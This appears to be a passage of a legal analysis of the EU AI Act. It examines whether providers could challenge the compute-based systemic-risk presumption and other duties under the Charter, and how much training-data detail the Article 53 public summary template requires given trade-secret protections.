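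Because the Act protects other fundamental rights, it is easier to defend than a law that only harmonised market rules. In *Sky*, the public's right to information outweighed freedom of contract, and the right to non-discrimination could likewise justify a duty to test hiring software. But each duty needs its own justification, and this argument supports bias testing much better than a duty to produce documents that nobody reads. A company's challenge would therefore be strongest against the duties least connected to protecting people.

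Gill-Pedro argues that the duties of providers of high-risk AI systems mainly serve the internal market, because they replace different national rules with one set for the whole EU. This weakens the claim that the duties exist only to protect rights. It also weakens the companies' case that the burdens are disproportionate, since without the Act they might have to comply with many national laws.

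### An example: the 10²⁵ presumption

Suppose a provider has trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the amount above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The model performs worse than some rivals trained with less computation, and few people use it. The provider argues that the presumption violates Article 16 because it is based on the computation used to train a model rather than the danger the model poses.

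The **interference** is easy to show, because the duties in Article 55 clearly meet the courts' definition.

The EU should have little difficulty meeting the first three conditions for justification. The threshold is in Article 51 of the Act, so the law provides for it. The provider can still sell its model, which leaves the essence of the freedom intact. Protecting the public from large-scale harm is a recognised aim.

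The provider has a better argument on suitability. The DSA's user threshold measures a platform's reach, which the General Court linked to the risk of harm. Computing power is less directly connected to harm. It does not measure how many people use a model, and better training methods let developers achieve more with fewer operations.

Still, models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount of computation before training ends. A measure does not have to be perfect to be suitable. The provider would need more than one weak model to show that the connection between computation and capability is so poor that the threshold is manifestly inappropriate.

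On **necessity**, the provider could suggest testing every model individually. The judges in *Amazon* rejected a similar proposal as slower and more expensive, and a court could plausibly do the same here, especially since serious testing is one of the duties that the threshold triggers. The provider could also propose a higher threshold. California's law on frontier models uses 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, which shows that a milder rule is workable. But that rule might not protect the public equally well, because it would leave out every model between the two thresholds.

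The AI Act is gentler than the DSA on the last question, whether the burden is excessive. Under the DSA, a platform with 45 million users cannot avoid designation by proving that it is harmless. Under the AI Act, a model provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission must also update the threshold as technology develops.

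A challenge to the presumption itself would therefore probably fail. The provider would have a stronger case if it submitted good evidence about its model and the Commission rejected that evidence without proper reasons. The court would then be reviewing one decision about one company, so the legislature's discretion would matter less. It would still give the Commission some latitude on technical questions, but it would check whether the Commission had its facts right and had considered the evidence.

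The provider's case may also get stronger over time, because as training runs grow, the compute threshold in Article 51 covers models that are no longer near the frontier. Courts normally judge a law by what the legislature knew when it adopted it, so this would not easily make Article 51 invalid. A provider could better use the argument to rebut its model's classification or to press the Commission to raise the threshold.

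### How a challenge could reach court

A company can hardly ever challenge EU legislation directly. It would have to show that the law affects it individually, in a way that sets it apart from everyone else, which a general rule for all providers does not do. It would also have to sue within about two months of publication, a period that ended in 2024 for the original Act and in October 2026 for the Omnibus.

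The more realistic route is to wait for a decision addressed to the company and ask the General Court to annul it. In the example, the provider could challenge the Commission's refusal to accept its rebuttal. It could add a plea of illegality, arguing that Article 51 is invalid and that the refusal is therefore invalid too. Whether it could also challenge the duties in Article 55 at the same time depends partly on the Commission's pending appeal in *Amazon*.

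The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents from providers and evaluate their models, if necessary with access to the source code. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the fine in the General Court, again with a plea of illegality. Even if the judges uphold the duty behind the fine, they can reduce the amount if they find it excessive, though they can also increase it.

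Most disputes about high-risk systems would start in the member states, because national authorities supervise most of those systems. A provider ordered to withdraw its hiring software could challenge the order in a national court and argue that the article of the AI Act behind the order violates the Charter. The court cannot declare an EU law invalid. If it seriously doubts that the article is valid, it must refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the Austrian body did in *Sky*. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the Omnibus clarified and expanded the AI Office's supervisory powers, so more cases may now go straight to the General Court.

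If a provider clearly could have challenged a Commission decision within two months but did not, it generally cannot contest that decision later through a national court.

Some losses of business may fall outside Article 16. The AI Act gives a compliant provider access to the market, but it does not require public bodies to buy from it. A public hospital or city council might study a lawful AI system and decide not to use it because of the risk to people's rights. Gill-Pedro argues that such a decision lies outside the scope of EU law, so the provider could not challenge it under the Charter.

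## How much about its training data can a provider be made to disclose?

Complying with most of the AI Act's duties takes a provider time and money. A duty to disclose can also deprive it of an advantage over its rivals, and it cannot make a secret confidential again after publishing it. Article 53 reduces this risk by requiring providers of general-purpose models to disclose different amounts of information to different audiences.

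The AI Office can obtain the most information. On request, a provider must give it technical documentation covering where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned the data. Companies that build products on the model receive what they need to understand it and to meet their own duties under the Act. The public gets only the training-data summary. The exemption for open-source models does not cover the summary.

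Under Article 53(7), any information that others obtain under Article 53 is subject to the confidentiality rules in Article 78, which require the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, point out that these rules limit what authorities may pass on. They do not release a provider from its own duty to publish the summary of its training data.

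Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, so how much it must disclose depends on what those words mean. According to recital 107, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights, for example by listing the main datasets and describing the remaining sources in prose. It should also take account of the need to protect trade secrets.

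### What the template requires

In July 2025 the European Commission turned this standard into a form, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. The form covers all kinds of data from every stage of training, whether or not copyright protects them.

In the first part, the provider identifies itself and its model, states when it last collected data, and describes the languages and types of content. The provider gives the amount of data only in broad ranges. For text, the ranges are less than 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

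The second part deals with the sources:

| Source | What the provider must name or state | What it may describe in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Free public datasets | Each large dataset, with a link | Smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images or other media | Nothing further required |
| Other private datasets | The main datasets whose use is publicly known | All others |
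| Websites it crawled | Its crawlers, the collection period and the most heavily used domain names | The kinds of website and content, and how the crawlers behaved |
| User data | Whether it used conversations with its models or data from its other services | The services concerned |
| AI-generated data | Any general-purpose model on the market that produced the data | Other models, including its own unreleased ones |
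| Anything else, such as books it scanned | Whether it used such data | The data and their sources |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same type that the provider used. For crawled websites, the provider must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized firms may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer, which is the only reduced requirement for them in the template.

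In the third part, the provider explains how it respected authors' and publishers' reservations against data mining, and how it removed illegal content.

The provider does not have to list individual works or reveal the exact mix of its sources. The Commission recommends but does not require that the provider tell rightsholders, on request, whether it used their content from a website that is not on the list.

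The rules require less disclosure when someone else did the crawling. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset. A provider that uses it must name the archive and explain in general terms how it chose pages, but it need not list any domain names. A publisher that can find its own site in Common Crawl may therefore still not know whether the provider kept those pages.

A provider must publish the summary by the time its model enters the EU market. For models already on that market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Providers of these older models may leave gaps in the summary if finding the information would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

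### How providers have complied

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, collects and grades the summaries. When enforcement began in August 2026, it had found 39 and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). It gave most summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. A later AIAL count, in *GPAI Training Transparency*, found 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to have none. Both figures for missing summaries are preliminary, and the later numbers may be higher partly because AIAL had searched for longer.

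*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) develops the grading method from the Act and the Commission's notice. AIAL concludes that most providers comply only in form, to avoid their real obligations. That may be true, but the template could also explain some of the low marks for usefulness. A provider could complete every field honestly and still leave a small publisher unable to tell whether the model had been trained on its articles.

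Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Office also launched a tool for complaints. AIAL, citing the news outlet Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating the summaries.

The Commission's best-known questions so far have been about safety incidents rather than training data, including the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that Uuk (2026) describes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. None of these accounts mentions a fine over a training-data summary. Even a strict AI Office would check only whether a provider had completed the template properly, because recital 108 rules out a work-by-work review of the training data.

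### The dispute over detail

Providers object that a list of sources shows their rivals which data were worth collecting. A developer may have to gather data, train test models and compare the results to learn this, and a competitor who can read the list saves part of that expense. Licences are sensitive too, because a publisher that knows whom a developer has paid can ask for a similar deal.

Margoni and King reply that the datasets would not reveal how a developer chose them, since many different filters could produce a similar collection. This is a good answer for a developer that wants to protect its selection method, but it is less convincing if the valuable part is the resulting list of good sources, because a rival can copy the list without knowing how the developer made it.

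The legislature wanted the summary to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so any fear providers have that it will help people sue them is hardly a reason to publish less.

Rightsholders and civil society groups argue that a vague summary makes those rights useless. A publisher that wants to sue must show that the provider used its work, and the evidence is on the provider's computers. In a case about Google's Gemini chatbot, for example, a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice about both the chatbot's answers and the training of the models behind it. Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, advised that the training questions were hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained the models on the publisher's articles.

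The opinion does not bind the Court, but it shows how a copyright claim can fail before anyone considers its merits. A list of domain names could supply some of the missing evidence, unlike a summary that mentioned only "news websites".

The Charter can be used to argue both for and against disclosure. The Commission's notice links the summary to intellectual property, which Article 17(2) protects, and to the right to an effective remedy. The provider's interests in secrecy weigh against these rights.

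### When training data are a trade secret

The Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

Margoni and King doubt that large collections of web pages often qualify as trade secrets, because they are too diffuse and come from sources that anyone can visit. They accept that specialised private collections, such as annotated medical images, may qualify. Their doubt about web data probably goes too far, because under the Directive information can be secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A developer's choice of websites could be a trade secret even if every site is public.

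A company cannot refuse every disclosure just because the information is a trade secret. Article 3(2) of the Directive allows disclosure where EU or national law requires or permits it, and Article 1(2)(b) preserves rules that require companies to reveal information in the public interest. Article 5 adds exceptions for freedom of expression, whistleblowing and the protection of other legitimate interests. A provider therefore cannot use the Directive to avoid publishing information that the AI Act requires it to publish. But the Directive does not settle how much the Act requires, so the Charter is still relevant to that question.

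The Directive does not say which fundamental right trade secrets belong to. Courts and scholars have linked them to three:

- Article 7, on private life, because the courts extend it to confidential business information
- Article 16, because companies use secrets to compete
- Article 17, because a secret can be a valuable asset

The choice among these rights can affect how strictly a court reviews a duty to disclose.

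### Amazon's confidential information

In *Amazon*, the General Court examined the same disclosures under both Article 16 and Article 7. One was the DSA's public register of advertisements, which shows each advertisement's content, who placed it, when it ran, whom it targeted and how many people it reached.

Amazon's economic study argued that rivals could copy an advertiser's strategy if they knew the content, targeting and success of its advertisements. The judges considered each in turn (paragraphs 107 to 112). Anyone can already see the content. Amazon had not shown that outsiders were unable to work out the targeting from the store and the product. And the register did not report higher sales, if that was what "success" meant.

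The DSA also gives approved researchers access to data that the public cannot see. The judges rejected Amazon's complaint that the amount of data was unlimited and the safeguards were too weak (paragraphs 113 to 119). A national authority must first make a reasoned request, and the researchers must show that they can keep the data confidential. The platform can ask the authority to change the request if complying would expose trade secrets.

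Under Article 7, the judges accepted that both duties interfere with the protection of confidential information. They then applied a stricter test than the "manifestly inappropriate" standard they had used for Article 16. The interference had to be strictly necessary, meaning no less harmful measure could reasonably achieve the aim equally well (paragraph 191). A provider that objects to revealing its training data should therefore rely on Article 7 as well as Article 16.

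Amazon lost on Article 7 too. It had not identified an alternative that would protect consumers equally well. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue, some of the information was already public, and each advertisement stays in the register for a limited time. The judges also noted that the law may intrude further on business activities than on other parts of private life.

An AI provider could distinguish its case from Amazon's on some of these points, because training data are central to its business and rivals can copy a published list and keep it indefinitely. But it would need better evidence of harm than Amazon had.

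### Dun & Bradstreet: who decides what stays secret?

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the company cited trade secrecy and refused to tell her more.

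The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) holds that a company that assesses a person by automated means must explain, in terms she can understand, how it actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. If the company thinks the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see.

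Austrian law had generally denied access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because a member state cannot settle in advance a question that authorities must decide case by case.

Margoni and King would apply the same procedure to the AI Act. A provider that wanted to leave information out of its summary would have to submit that information to the AI Office and justify each claim of secrecy. The AI Office would give a reasoned decision, which the provider could challenge in court. Even if the provider won, it would have to publish a general description that outsiders could understand. The AI Office would also keep a public register of anonymised decisions to discourage exaggerated claims.

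The judgment supports only part of this plan. CK had a personal right to information about one decision, so an authority could tailor the disclosure to her needs. Article 53(1)(d) gives no such right to an individual author. The provider publishes a single summary that anyone, including competitors, can read. The Commission has also settled much of the balance in advance through the template. The Court's criticism of Austria concerned a national law that overrode a balance required by EU law, so it does not clearly apply to the template.

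The principle that a company may not be the final judge of its own secrets does carry over, because it is not limited to data protection. In *Antea Polska* (C-54/21), a public procurement case, the Court held that an authority must check a bidder's claim of secrecy instead of simply accepting it. If an AI provider leaves a required field blank and says the answer is secret, the AI Office should likewise demand the information in confidence and decide for itself whether it is secret.

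But neither judgment lets the AI Office make providers publish more than the Act requires. Margoni and King want public summaries to identify categories of licensed material and to measure how well providers respect copyright reservations. To make that compulsory, the Commission would at least have to revise the template.

### An example: three requests for information

Suppose a large company has trained a model on 400,000 websites it crawled, a newspaper archive it licensed, and several public datasets. A group of authors wants the company to publish a list of the websites, the name and price of the archive, and the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

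The template requires the company to list 40,000 domain names from its web crawl. A small firm would have to list only 1,000. The company could argue that its selection of sites is a trade secret. A court would probably still uphold the duty, because the template does not require the company to disclose how much it took from each site, and authors need the names to find out whether they may have a claim.

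A duty to publish all 400,000 names would be harder to defend. The company could instead answer each website owner who asked, which would tell owners what they need to know and reveal less to competitors. This alternative would help the company under the strict necessity test in Article 7, but it would help little if the company refused to answer, as it is currently allowed to do.

For the newspaper archive, the company only has to state that it has licensed material and that the material is text. The Commission reasons that the rightsholders already know about the licence because they are parties to it. That reasoning is weaker for a freelance journalist who kept the rights to some articles in the archive.

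The authors could also point to recital 107, which suggests that providers list "large private or public databases or data archives". Requiring the company to name the archive would therefore fit the Act, although the recital gives this only as an example and the template does not require it. A duty to publish the archive's price would probably be disproportionate, because authors do not need the price to discover whether the model used their work, and publishing it would help the company's rivals and other publishers in negotiations.

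The template does not require the company to reveal the exact mix of its training data. The company's claim to secrecy is strongest here, because the mix may result from expensive experiments and outsiders would struggle to work it out from a list of sources. An author can usually prove copying without knowing what share of the data came from newspapers. The AI Office could still ask for the figures in confidence if it needed them to supervise the model. If the share became relevant to a claim for damages, a court could examine the figures itself and decide how much the author should see.
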